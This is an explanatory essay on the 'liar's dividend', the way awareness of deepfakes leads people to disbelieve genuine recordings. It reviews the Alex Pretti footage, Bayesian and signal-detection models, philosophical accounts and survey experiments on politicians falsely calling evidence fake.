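# Disbelief in genuine evidence as a harm of synthetic media, and what it could do to the oversight of AI

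## How disbelief differs from deception

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person or event. Most of the worry about deepfakes concerns deception, in which people take fabricated material for genuine. But people who know that recordings can be fabricated may also stop believing genuine ones, and someone incriminated by a genuine recording can benefit by calling it fake. Legal scholars named this benefit the liar's dividend. It matters for elections, courts and war reporting. It could also matter for the oversight of AI, because the people who judge whether an AI system has misbehaved rely heavily on transcripts, logs and test results, which someone could fabricate.

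Both errors arose around the death of Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse whom Border Patrol officers shot and killed in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. Four days later, two videos emerged of a confrontation on 13 January. Biesecker and Bedayn (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *11 days before he was shot and killed by ICE, Alex Pretti ...*, that the videos show Pretti kicking out the taillight of a federal vehicle and an officer getting out and pulling him to the ground. A crew from The News Movement, an online outlet, filmed one video, and Max Shapiro, a local lawyer, filmed the other on his phone. Snopes found the footage real in *Real videos show confrontation between Alex Pretti and federal officers*, and Pretti's family and their lawyer confirmed it.

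Some people still rejected the footage. *"That's AI" (It Isn't)* (2026), from the newsletter The Present Age, collected comments on posts that shared it. One user wrote, "This is AI slop video." Another said they would discount the video unless whoever shot it and at least one other witness gave sworn testimony. The newsletter doesn't count such comments, so it shows that people made this mistake but not how many did.

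In the same week, AI-altered images of the shooting misled people. Someone used an AI tool to sharpen a blurry frame, and the tool invented details, including an officer with no head. *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (The Peninsula, 2026) reports that Senator Dick Durbin displayed the result on the Senate floor and that his office later admitted staff had not noticed the alteration. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) checks a viral picture in which Pretti appears to hold a handgun, though video of the scene shows a phone.

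Durbin's staff believed a fake image, while the commenters rejected a genuine video. Trying to prevent one mistake can encourage the other. Widespread warnings that AI images of the shooting are circulating may lead a Senate office to check its pictures more carefully, but they also give the commenters another reason to dismiss the genuine video.

### Where the idea came from

The argument goes back to *Deepfakes*, a February 2018 post by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron on the national-security site Lawfare. They mostly listed fakes that people might believe, such as videos of officials taking bribes, soldiers murdering civilians, or an emergency agency announcing a missile strike. But they also wrote that the public "may become more willing to disbelieve true but uncomfortable facts". People already resist such facts, and knowing that deepfakes are everywhere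 would give them an excuse.

The name "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes*, a long law review article by Chesney and Citron (2018), whose manuscript is dated 14 July 2018. The draft introduced the term a little hesitantly, as "what might be understood as a 'liar's dividend'". The California Law Review published the article in 2019 with the firmer wording "what we call the 'liar's dividend'".

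Chesney and Citron put the "liar's dividend" at the end of their survey of harms and called it "different in kind". Each earlier harm required an audience to believe in something fictional, whereas here the lie is a denial. They described two ways to make the denial. An accused person could produce doctored video that seems to contradict the accusation. This is risky, and it is still deception, since it works only if someone believes the doctored video. Or the accused could produce nothing and denounce the authentic recording as a deepfake. Later writers generally use the term to mean this second tactic.

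They argued, without data, that the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. By this argument, a liar can benefit before many good fakes are in circulation, or even before any exist, because the audience needs only to have heard of convincing fakes. The worry has persisted. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, recommended more media and AI literacy but conceded a few lines later that raising awareness can itself add to uncertainty and distrust.

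*Deep Fakes and the New Disinformation War* (2018), an essay by Chesney and Citron in Foreign Affairs, brought the idea to a wider readership. Chesney and Citron suggested that Donald Trump could more easily have disputed the audiotape on which he brags about groping women if deepfakes had been common during the 2016 US election. They also said that the public might trust news in general less, and that journalists might hesitate to publish genuine footage. These three claims appear within a few lines of each other and are easy to read as one, but each could be true while the others are false.

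### Four effects and what would show each

Some denials target a single item. In September 2025, a widely shared video showed someone throwing black bags out of a White House window. Trump called it "probably AI-generated", although his own staff had confirmed that it was real, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. To test whether such a denial works, a researcher shows everyone the same genuine item, randomly chooses who also hears the denial, and compares the two groups. The comparison should measure belief in the item and support for the accused separately, since a loyal voter may accept that a recording is real and forgive what it shows. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff and colleagues measured both, along with trust in the media. They found that falsely claiming misinformation could raise a politician's support, while trust in the media was generally unharmed.

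A general tendency to judge things fake is broader, affecting even footage that nobody has denied and that incriminates no one. Researchers can detect it only with a test that mixes genuine and fabricated items. A person who answers "fake" every time would get full marks on a test containing only fakes and zero on one containing only genuine items, and the researcher could not tell from the zero whether the person was too suspicious or simply bad at telling real from fake.

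Loss of discernment means that people get worse at telling fakes from genuine items, so they accept more fakes and also reject more genuine items. This can happen without anyone becoming more suspicious, simply because fakes have improved. Researchers can detect it with the same mixed test, provided they calculate the right quantity from the answers.

Trust in institutions such as the news media is an attitude to a source, and surveys measure it by asking people how far they trust that source. A person can think poorly of broadcasters and still believe a bystander's phone video. The main difficulty is establishing what caused a change in trust. Chesney and Citron observed that distrust of traditional news had been mounting for years, with politicians stoking it, so a decline in polled trust is weak evidence about the effect of synthetic media. A better method is an experiment that exposes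 one randomly chosen group to deepfakes, or to warnings about them, and then asks all participants the trust questions.

The Pretti comments fit this scheme awkwardly because they were denials of a single item but came from onlookers with nothing to hide. According to the newsletter, these people denied the footage because it complicated a story in which they had an emotional stake. If so, they would not necessarily have doubted a video that supported their side, and a test for a general lean toward disbelief might have found none.

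### Truth default, discernment and response bias

People tend to accept what others tell or show them until something arouses suspicion. The communication researcher Timothy Levine made this tendency the centre of truth-default theory. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people spontaneously considered whether a message was true less than 10% of the time. The paper describes this habit as rational, since misinformation makes up only a fraction of what people meet online. The habit does leave people exposed on the rare occasions when someone lies to them.

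The truth default also complicates measurement. Tulin and colleagues note that just asking someone to judge whether a statement is accurate may be enough to arouse suspicion. Nearly every experiment on fakes does this, so its participants are already less trusting than most people scrolling through a feed, and its results may overstate how much disbelief there is outside the laboratory. Comparisons between two groups who are both asked the question are more reliable.

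Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a lean towards one answer from a loss of discernment. The theory assumes that every item gives a viewer some impression of how genuine it is. Genuine items seem more genuine on average, but some fakes seem more genuine than some genuine items. The viewer picks a cut-off, accepts whatever falls above it and calls the rest fake. Discernment, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions given by genuine and fake items, measured in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the viewer cannot tell genuine items from fakes. Response bias, written c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive when the viewer leans towards answering "fake" and negative when the viewer leans towards "genuine".

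Both come from two observed proportions. Let H be the share of genuine items that the viewer accepts and F the share of fakes that the viewer accepts, and let z turn a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Then, if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Tulin and colleagues put these measures to use with 897 Canadian adults, to whom they showed explainer videos on making political disinformation or art with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The videos made participants readier to call online news false and did not improve their ability to tell true from false. Suspicion went up, in other words, and skill did not. (Their bias index runs the opposite way, so a negative score in their paper corresponds to a positive c.)

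A worked example shows how much harm such a shift can do. It starts with a viewer who has a d' of 1.5 and no lean, then moves the cut-off to c = 0.5 without changing the viewer's discernment. For comparison, the last row of the table describes a viewer with no lean whose discernment has dropped to 1.0.

| Viewer | d' | c | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | Accuracy, feed half genuine | Accuracy, feed 95% genuine |
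|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| Leans towards "fake" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 11% | 75% | 61% |
| Less discerning | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |

The leaning viewer does better if only fakes are counted, because acceptance of fakes has fallen by half. On a test with equal numbers of genuine and fake items, a common laboratory design, the lean seems nearly harmless, lowering accuracy by about two or three points. In a feed that is 95% genuine, it lowers accuracy by 16 points. Out of 1,000 items in that feed, the viewer now rejects 381 of the 950 genuine ones, up from 215, and avoids about six more of the 50 fakes. The viewer therefore rejects about 27 more genuine items for each extra fake caught.

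Many studies measure discernment by subtracting people's belief in fakes from their belief in genuine items. Here that difference shrinks from 55 percentage points to 49, which looks like a loss of discernment even though d' has not changed. Subtraction can also make a warning look successful when it has lowered belief in genuine news as well as in fakes, which is why Tulin and colleagues chose the signal detection measure instead.

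### Why warranted caution is a different matter

Where fakes are common, or where believing one would be disastrous, it is sensible to doubt more and set a stricter cut-off. The same model gives a rough idea of how strict. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a viewer with a d' of 1.5 does best with c = 0.5 when about 68% of the items are fake. In the feed that is 95% genuine, the same cut-off makes sense only if accepting a fake does about 40 times as much damage as rejecting something real. A finance clerk who hears the boss's voice on the phone asking for an urgent transfer may well be in that position, but someone looking at ordinary news footage hardly ever is. If the mistakes are equally harmful, the best cut-off for that feed is close to −2, where the viewer accepts almost everything, much as people do under the truth default.

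Generalized disbelief is increased doubt about a whole kind of evidence, including genuine items, beyond what the actual share of fakes warrants, and the harm lies in that excess. Showing that it exists therefore requires some account of how common fakes are in the setting concerned, as well as how suspicious people have become. A rise in c alone is not enough. How much credibility a particular recording should lose once fabrication becomes easy is a separate question for Bayesian reasoning.

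Caution also differs from disbelief in that a cautious person waits for more evidence before judging. Someone who saw the Pretti footage on 28 January and waited for a second source soon had Shapiro's video and the family's confirmation. Checking of this kind adds information, so it can raise d', which means the viewer accepts more genuine items and fewer fakes. The commenters who called the video obviously fake made a confident judgement without waiting, and they were wrong.

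## Theories of why fakes weaken genuine evidence

Once fakes are easy to make, a viewer has some reason to trust every recording a little less. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. It uses odds, so a 10% chance counts as odds of 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(record if the event happened) / P(record if it did not)

The prior odds describe what the viewer believed before seeing the recording, and the posterior odds describe what the viewer should believe afterwards.

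Suppose a video seems to show a mayor taking a bribe, and a viewer had thought it 10% likely that the mayor took one. If the mayor did, there was perhaps a 50% chance that someone would film it and release the footage, so the numerator of the fraction is 0.5. The denominator is the fabrication rate, the chance that such a video would surface if the mayor took no bribe. The last column of the table is for a second viewer, who had thought a bribe 50% likely before seeing the video.

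| Fabrication rate | Top of the fraction ÷ bottom | Belief after the video, starting from 10% | Belief after the video, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 53% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 18% | 67% |

Every row could describe the same genuine footage, with only the chance of such a video appearing without a bribe changing. A surprising accusation loses the most credibility, because the viewer who started at 10% was relying on the video for nearly all of the case. The two viewers began 40 points apart. The video brings them within about 7 points of each other where fakes are rare, but leaves them almost 50 points apart where fakes are common, even though both have reasoned correctly.

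In practice, viewers have to guess the fabrication rate. If the true rate is 0.005 but a viewer believes it is 0.05, the viewer ends up at 53% instead of the 92% that the evidence supports. The 39-point difference is generalized disbelief, the belief lost by overestimating how often people fabricate such things. If the true rate has risen to 0.05, then 53% is correct. A guilty mayor benefits in both cases, so a liar's dividend can exist even among viewers who judge the risk of fabrication correctly.

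An innocent mayor would call the video fake, and a guilty one probably would too, so the denial is almost no evidence that the video is fake. Under the formula, the denial should affect only viewers who had not considered fabrication, or whom the mayor persuades that fabrication is more common than they had thought.

Even at a fabrication rate of 0.25, the video in this example doubles the odds that the mayor is guilty. Ignoring it completely would be rational only if such a video were as likely to appear without a bribe as with one. Ferrara (2026) therefore goes further than Bayes' rule allows here when warning, in *The Generative AI Paradox*, that societies may "rationally discount digital evidence altogether". Ferrara's more modest point, that people will have to spend more time and money establishing what happened, doesn't depend on that condition.

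### The information that a video carries

The philosopher Don Fallis also uses the fraction in Bayes' rule to measure the information in a video, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Fallis says that a signal R carries the information that S is true if R is more likely when S is true than when S is false. The higher the ratio P(R | S) / P(R | not-S), the more information R carries. Deepfakes raise the denominator, so even genuine videos carry less information. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust video partly because faking it has taken so much time and money.

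Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, explain the argument with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright bands. When harmless milk snakes with similar bands appear, the bands become a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed. In their video example, a clip of a politician committing a crime had a 90% chance of being true before deepfakes and has a 50% chance now. The odds that it is true have fallen ninefold, from 9:1 to 1:1.

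How much information a signal carries depends partly on who receives it. A predator that could tell the two snakes apart would lose no information, and a viewer who spots half of all fakes faces only half the fabrication rate. Better discernment therefore restores some of the information that fakes take away. But the measure depends on how common convincing fakes actually are, whatever people believe about them. Fallis therefore explains why some loss of trust is justified, but gives no reason to expect people to doubt more than they should, which is what makes disbelief generalized. The argument also establishes only the direction of the change, so it holds whether a ratio falls from 1,000 to 900 or from 100 to 2.

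*Real Fakes*, by the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2022), distinguishes three ways fakes can do damage. They can make people believe something false, stop people believing something true, or undermine warrant, which is roughly the quality that turns a true belief into knowledge. Harris argues that fakes can take away a person's knowledge even when that person's beliefs stay true.

*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023) develops a version of this last worry in which it hardly matters how common fakes are. The title refers to a thought experiment about a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true, but many philosophers deny that it is knowledge, because the driver could so easily have been looking at a façade. In the same way, the paper argues, a single sophisticated deepfake that someone might easily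 have watched is enough to make true beliefs from video unsafe, meaning that they could easily have been false. This may be right about what counts as knowledge, but it is a poor guide to how confident a viewer should be, since a handful of fakes barely changes the ratio of fake to genuine videos. No survey could detect this loss of knowledge either, because people can go on believing genuine videos, and being right, without any sign that their beliefs have stopped counting as knowledge.

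### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from the premise that most knowledge of public events comes from testimony, meaning what people tell one another. Relying on testimony is reasonable because speakers who prove insincere or incompetent lose their reputations. Rini argues that recordings support this system as an "epistemic backstop" in two ways.

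Acute correction happens when a recording overturns what someone has claimed. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, then handed over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official at Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only through his body. This defense failed, and he soon resigned.

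Passive regulation is the effect of knowing that a recording might exist. People who describe a public event know that a phone or security camera may have recorded it, so they have a reason to be accurate even if nobody ever plays a recording. Rini considers this the more important of the two functions. She limits passive regulation to public events, since most people do not expect anyone to record what they say at home.

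Rini fears a series of "backstop crises". In each, an incriminating tape surfaces, the person on it calls it a deepfake, experts argue over milliseconds of lip movement, and opinion divides by party. Whoever turns out to be right, people have seen a seemingly decisive recording reasonably challenged, and they carry that doubt over to the next one. Rini expects recordings eventually to become like paintings, which are only as reliable as their painters. She recalls a painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that didn't match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that the painter had moved things around for effect. If recordings became only as reliable as the people who supplied them, they would be another form of testimony, and in her view people could no longer use them to correct or regulate testimony. People would then have less reason to tell the truth about public events.

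In Bayesian terms, a backstop crisis raises people's estimate of the fabrication rate. Some of that rise is justified if the disputed tape was a convincing fake. If the tape was genuine, the true rate hasn't changed, and any lasting rise in doubt is excessive unless the dispute taught people something true about how easy fabrication had become. Rini thus identifies a cause of generalized disbelief that Fallis does not. She also says she would doubt a tape in which Donald Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence, because so many people would have a motive to fake one. The fabrication rate may be high for recordings of a president but close to zero for those of a town councillor.

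Rini gives several reasons why synthetic video may threaten testimony even though Photoshop, and the airbrush long before it, made photographs easy to alter without destroying it. Video with sound grips people more than still photographs do, so learning that it is unreliable may be more disturbing. Machine learning can produce so many fakes that people give up on judging any of them, and it can produce a fake quickly enough to answer a challenge. In 2016 Trump's campaign dismissed a claim that its manager had grabbed a reporter, saying that no camera had caught it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. At a fabrication rate of 0.05, two such videos from unconnected people would together raise the confidence of the doubtful viewer in the table from 10% to 92%. The second video would add little or nothing if one person could easily have faked both.

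The fourth reply seems the strongest. Doubts about photographs did less damage because people could ask to see the video, but they have no similar backup when they doubt a video.

The claims about passive regulation have much less support. Rini "suspects" that people misreport events less than they did before recording became widespread, and illustrates this with political stories, some of which could as easily support the opposite view. For example, Fukuda lied to the public about a conversation with a journalist, so the possibility of a recording did not restrain him. Rini calls her claims about the consequences speculative and somewhat vague. She was trying to look five or ten years ahead, and five years have now passed.

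Rini also answers readers who think that people should never have trusted recordings so much. She argues that, even if they are right, nobody alive in a rich country has lived without that trust, and people who have to rely on testimony alone may become gullible or paranoid before they learn new habits. She notes that some groups have more to lose. Phone videos of police brutality against Black Americans have forced audiences to accept what they would not believe on the victims' word. The table supports this point, since the viewer who started out doubtful loses far more of the video's effect than the viewer who already suspected the mayor.

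### Whether trust ever rested on the recording itself

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that people who look at news photographs have always depended on photographers and editors, and on the penalties for cheating. He compares this to reading a thermometer, where we rely on no one in particular but still depend on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, and on the norms that keep them careful. He therefore rejects the idea that video once gave viewers something like direct sight and is about to stop doing so. Deepfakes break the norms for making and sharing images, as do misleading edits and false captions, so Habgood-Coote calls them a "quantitative downgrade" in a practice that was never free of deception.

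Habgood-Coote supports this with history. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of spirits, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert sold pictures of Paris Commune atrocities that he had made by posing actors and pasting on the heads of real Communards. Film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. The editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that everybody fakes. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote describes how newspaper journalists came to treat faking as a professional disgrace, and how press photographers used the same accusation against colleagues who altered pictures. Faking did not disappear, but this change in conduct let readers tell again which pictures deserved trust, without any new device for detecting fakes.

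The history shows that widespread fakery doesn't have to end trust in pictures for good, but it's weaker evidence that trust will recover this time. The press photographers worked for editors who could fire them, whereas much of today's important footage comes from bystanders and anonymous accounts that no profession can discipline. The recovery also took years, which is consistent with the painful transition that Rini predicts.

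Habgood-Coote also argues, more ambitiously, that manipulation was so common in the past that anyone who thinks deepfakes will ruin video as a source of knowledge must also give up most knowledge from older recordings. This doesn't follow if the share of misleading recordings differs between the two periods. Relying on pictures may work when one in twenty is misleading and fail when half are. Readers in the worst periods of newspaper fakery may also have been wrong to believe the pictures.

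One of Habgood-Coote's supporting points is also out of date. He emphasised that deepfakes were crude, citing a 2022 fake of President Zelensky whose head did not sit properly on his neck, and that making a convincing one took a lot of skill. By January 2026, Ferrara was describing convincing synthetic text, images, audio and video produced at negligible cost. The argument about norms doesn't depend on fakes being crude, but it now has to account for many more potential cheats.

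Habgood-Coote's best argument against Rini, made in a footnote, is that sources of the same kind may be able to check one another, as when several witnesses tell the same story separately. Rini assumes that only evidence of a different and more direct kind can keep testimony honest. Bayes' rule supports Habgood-Coote, because a source can help check others as long as it is more likely to report something when it's true than when it's false, and goes wrong for different reasons than they do. Recordings could therefore still correct testimony after losing their special status, but each one would count for less, which leaves Fallis's question of how much less. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, takes a position close to Habgood-Coote's and looks for backstops in institutions rather than in digital tools.

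### What keeps signals honest

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in video but deny that the loss is serious. They draw on the study of animal communication, where animals keep using signals even though cheating is common. Signals can stay honest when both sides gain from honesty, as parents and chicks do from honest begging, and as buyers and most sellers on eBay do from accurate photographs. Some signals are also hard to fake because of how the body or the camera works. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow, and in 2022 a convincing deepfake still needed a good graphics processor, extensive source footage and some skill. Punishment can also deter cheating, among animals as well as at newspapers and scientific journals.

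Their other main argument is that trust can survive many fakes if being fooled does little harm. Insects may keep visiting flowers even if most are empty mimics, provided that an empty flower wastes little time and a full one is valuable. Likewise, if most fakes are funny cat videos, people are better off continuing to trust video, even if they are occasionally fooled. The previous section's calculation of the best cut-off uses the same reasoning.

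The argument that video stays reliable because fakes are harder to make than genuine recordings is now much weaker. Atencia-Linares and Artiga conceded that video might stop working as a signal if honest and dishonest versions became equally easy to produce, and this is now nearly true for many kinds of clip. Trust in holiday pictures and flat listings still has some protection, because the people involved share interests and mistakes do little harm. Recordings that accuse someone have far less protection, because the accused and the audience want different things, and believing a fake or dismissing a genuine recording may ruin a person or decide an election. Trust in everyday video could therefore remain high while trust in incriminating video falls.

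They also argue that fakes limit themselves. Milk snakes need predators to fear their bands, and a deepfake works only while people trust video, so fakers lose if they become too numerous. This limit applies to fakers who want to be believed, but not to someone who gains when the audience believes nothing. The mayor who issues a false denial benefits as trust in video falls, and Rini describes authoritarian governments that flood the public with contradictory stories to create this kind of distrust.

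### How signing can hurt unsigned recordings

A provenance record is verifiable information about where a file came from and how it has been changed, often secured with a cryptographic signature. A camera that signs its footage gives viewers a way to recognise that footage as genuine. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, worked out what happens to genuine footage that has no signature.

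Their model concerns an unsigned political recording that has passed an automatic detector. Let π be the share of circulating recordings that are synthetic, s the share of synthetic recordings that the detector catches, f the share of genuine ones that it wrongly flags, and v the share of genuine ones that carry a signature no forger can copy. (The book writes c for v, but c already stands for response bias here.) Then:

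P(genuine | unsigned, passes) = (1 − π)(1 − v)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − v)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus this probability. With f at 5%, the equation gives these levels of credibility:

| Share synthetic | Detector catches | No genuine recordings signed | 90% of genuine recordings signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 97% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
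| 30% | 70% | 88% | 42% |
| 30% | 90% | 96% | 69% |

The last row is easiest to follow with 1,000 recordings, 700 of them genuine. With no signing, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes get past the detector, so a recording that passes is very probably real. If 90% of the genuine recordings are signed, the unsigned recordings that pass include only about 67 genuine ones, alongside the same 30 fakes. The number of fakes and the detector's accuracy haven't changed, but a politician who says "that's fake" about an unsigned recording that passes now has a 31% chance of being right, up from 4%.

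Darapaneni and colleagues think signing is supposed to make people doubt unsigned material, because that doubt gives others a reason to sign. They expect campaigns to sign whatever they want people to believe. That is reasonable for campaigns, but a witness with an old phone may be unable to sign a recording, and a source who fears reprisals may not want a signature attached. The book also notes that people can remove these records and that WhatsApp strips metadata by default. Trusting unsigned material less is correct on average, but it also harms honest people who had no choice, some of whom will have recordings that a powerful person wants to deny. Few recordings carried signatures in 2026, so this is mainly a forecast of what would happen if signing succeeded.

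Signing also magnifies the effect of mistakes about how common fakes are. Suppose a viewer relies on the weaker detector and believes that 30% of recordings are synthetic when the true figure is 10%. The viewer underrates an unsigned recording by about 9 points with no signing and by about 32 points with 90% signing. The π in the equation is the actual share of synthetic recordings, so the equation describes only viewers who have that share right.

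The overall share of fakes can also mislead because it doesn't show how common fakes are among videos of a particular kind. Suppose one accused mayor in ten has taken a bribe and the other probabilities are the same as in the first example. About 8% of bribery videos are fake if the fabrication rate is 0.005, and about 47% are if it is 0.05. Either could be true in a country where fakes are a tiny fraction of all video. A viewer judging a bribery video therefore needs to know the share of fakes among bribery videos, which is much harder to find out.

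The authors admit that many voters may not update their beliefs this way at all, and that π depends on what campaigns and platforms choose to do. They suggest that if voters mostly keep their existing views, the main effect of fakes is to give people an excuse to disbelieve genuine recordings they would rather not accept.

### What each theory predicts

All these accounts allow for some loss of belief in genuine recordings, so finding a loss is not enough to show which account is right. They differ in which recordings they predict people will doubt and what they predict will trigger the doubt. Fallis's account and the signing model describe what the evidence supports, so the predictions in their rows of the table depend on people responding to it sensibly.

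| Account | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fallis | Belief in genuine recordings falls where convincing fakes are common and hard to spot, and recovers as detection improves | Doubt that bears no relation to the number or quality of fakes |
| Rini | A publicised dispute over one recording lowers belief in later, unrelated ones, even if the first proves genuine | Doubt that stays with the disputed recording |
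| Habgood-Coote | Trust depends on the source, and outlets that punish fakery keep it | Equal doubt about careful outlets and anonymous accounts |
| Atencia-Linares and Artiga | People keep trusting video in general, because most fakes do them little harm | Widespread refusal to rely on ordinary footage |
| Darapaneni and colleagues | As signing spreads, people believe unsigned genuine recordings less | No change in belief when signatures become normal |

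Habgood-Coote's prediction has a counterpart in an economic model by Campante and co-authors, in which more fakes can increase demand for trusted news sources. Rini makes another prediction that is much harder to check. If passive regulation is real, public figures should start lying more freely about events that cameras may have caught, even when no recording comes to light. An experiment on whether people believe videos would not detect this, because the change would be in what public figures are willing to say.

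## When public figures call genuine evidence fake: experiments

Chesney and Citron had no data when they argued that guilty people could gain by calling genuine recordings fake. Schiff and colleagues ran the first experiments on the idea, five online surveys of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, or the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. Each had made remarks that were arguably insensitive or embarrassing, and none was in office or running for office. The researchers then showed some participants a reply that the politician had never given.

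Some of these invented replies falsely claimed that the story was misinformation, using one of two strategies. One raised uncertainty by stressing how hard it is to know what is true these days. The researchers based it partly on a remark by Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, that "You can forge anything these days." The other rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. Both replies used "false and misleading" instead of "fake news", a phrase that a pilot study had found polarizing.

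About three quarters of the participants read about the scandal, and the rest watched a clip of roughly ten seconds. In the two studies that used both formats, the text was a transcript of the clip.

### Gains against written reports

The false claims increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report. The researchers measured support with an index that combined participants' answers about whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate to them. Across four studies, the uncertainty reply raised this index by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying reply raised it by 0.21. A gain of 0.2 means that the average person who saw the reply was more supportive than about 58% of those who saw no reply. Seven of the eight separate comparisons were statistically significant, and the eighth, for the uncertainty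 reply in the second study, showed a borderline gain of 0.08.

In the first study, 44% of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. In the fourth study, false claims won support mainly within the politician's own party, while most of the opponents they moved only became less hostile. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* gives the full spread of answers. Among people from the opposing party, the share who strongly refused their support fell from 72% to 55% with the uncertainty reply and 59% with the rallying reply, but the share offering support rose only from 3% to 6% and 4%, respectively. In the politician's own party, the share offering support rose from 23% to 40% and 36%.

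Both the uncertainty reply and the rallying reply worked on nearly everyone, although Schiff and colleagues had expected the first to work best on independents and the second to work best on the politician's own party. The rallying reply did help the politician most within the party, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also helped by 0.17 among opponents. The precise wording of the excuse may therefore matter less than whether the politician gave one.

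It's less clear whether people stopped believing in the scandal. The first, second and fourth studies found no change, but participants were asked whether they believed "the story about the politician", which some could have taken to mean the politician's own version. In the fifth study, participants were shown a quote of the offensive remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it. Among those who saw no reply, 44% believed the politician did, compared with 36% after the uncertainty reply and 35% after the rallying reply. This study used only written reports, so it doesn't show whether the replies also reduce belief in video.

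Where the claim raised support, it may not have done so by changing what people believed. In the second study, participants who accepted the politician's claim were more supportive but no less likely to believe in the scandal. The researchers called this result puzzling and suggested that some voters may like a politician who stands up to the media, whatever they think happened.

Trust in the media did not fall in any of the four studies that used silence as the comparison. It had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no reply said they trusted the media.

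### Comparison with a plain denial

Politicians could deny their words long before anyone worried about deepfakes, so if the fear of fakes gives liars an extra advantage, claiming fakery should work better than a plain denial. In their third study, in October 2021, Schiff and colleagues showed 2,996 people a written account of a scandal, followed by the uncertainty reply, a plain denial or an apology modelled on one Murtha had made.

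The uncertainty reply beat the plain denial by only 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.167). If the two replies worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The implied 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.15, so claiming fakery may add nothing to a plain denial, or it may add almost as much as the uncertainty reply gained over silence.

The table gives the effect of the uncertainty reply on people who read about the scandal, in standard deviations.

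| Uncertainty reply compared with | Support for the politician | Belief in the scandal | Trust in the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | +0.17 | −0.15 in the fifth study, no change in three others | No change |
| An apology | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| A plain denial | +0.06 (p = 0.167) | −0.08 (p = 0.054) | No significant difference |

None of the studies compared a plain denial with silence. Subtracting 0.06 from 0.17 suggests that a denial would gain about 0.11 over silence, or roughly two thirds of what the claim of fakery gained. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

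The third study was also a weak test of the fear of deepfakes, because its evidence was a written report. Calling a report false and misleading adds little to a plain denial such as "I didn't say it". Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may have become more effective now that people know about fakes. If so, comparing the two replies would miss part of the effect.

A researcher could test that possibility by teaching a random half of the participants about deepfakes before everyone reads a plain denial. If Chesney and Citron are right, the denial should work better on those who had the lesson. The closest existing evidence points weakly the other way. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* reports an exploratory analysis in which, among people from the opposing party, the rallying reply worked better on those less familiar with deepfakes.

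### Why video may be harder to deny

The first and fourth studies included video, and each compared both strategies with silence. In three of these four comparisons, calling the clip a deepfake did not reliably raise support. The exception was the rallying reply in November 2022, which raised it by 0.14 standard deviations.

Between the first study and the fourth, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The fourth study also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and its participants came from a different recruitment company and paid closer attention. A single positive result isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

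The finding that denials fail against video also depends on how the results are grouped. Schiff and colleagues had planned to combine the two strategies but reported them separately on reviewers' advice. Analyzed together, the two strategies raised support after a video by 0.11 standard deviations in the fourth study, on an index that left out donations. The effect is small but statistically significant, so the evidence from late 2022 is less reassuring than the evidence from early 2021.

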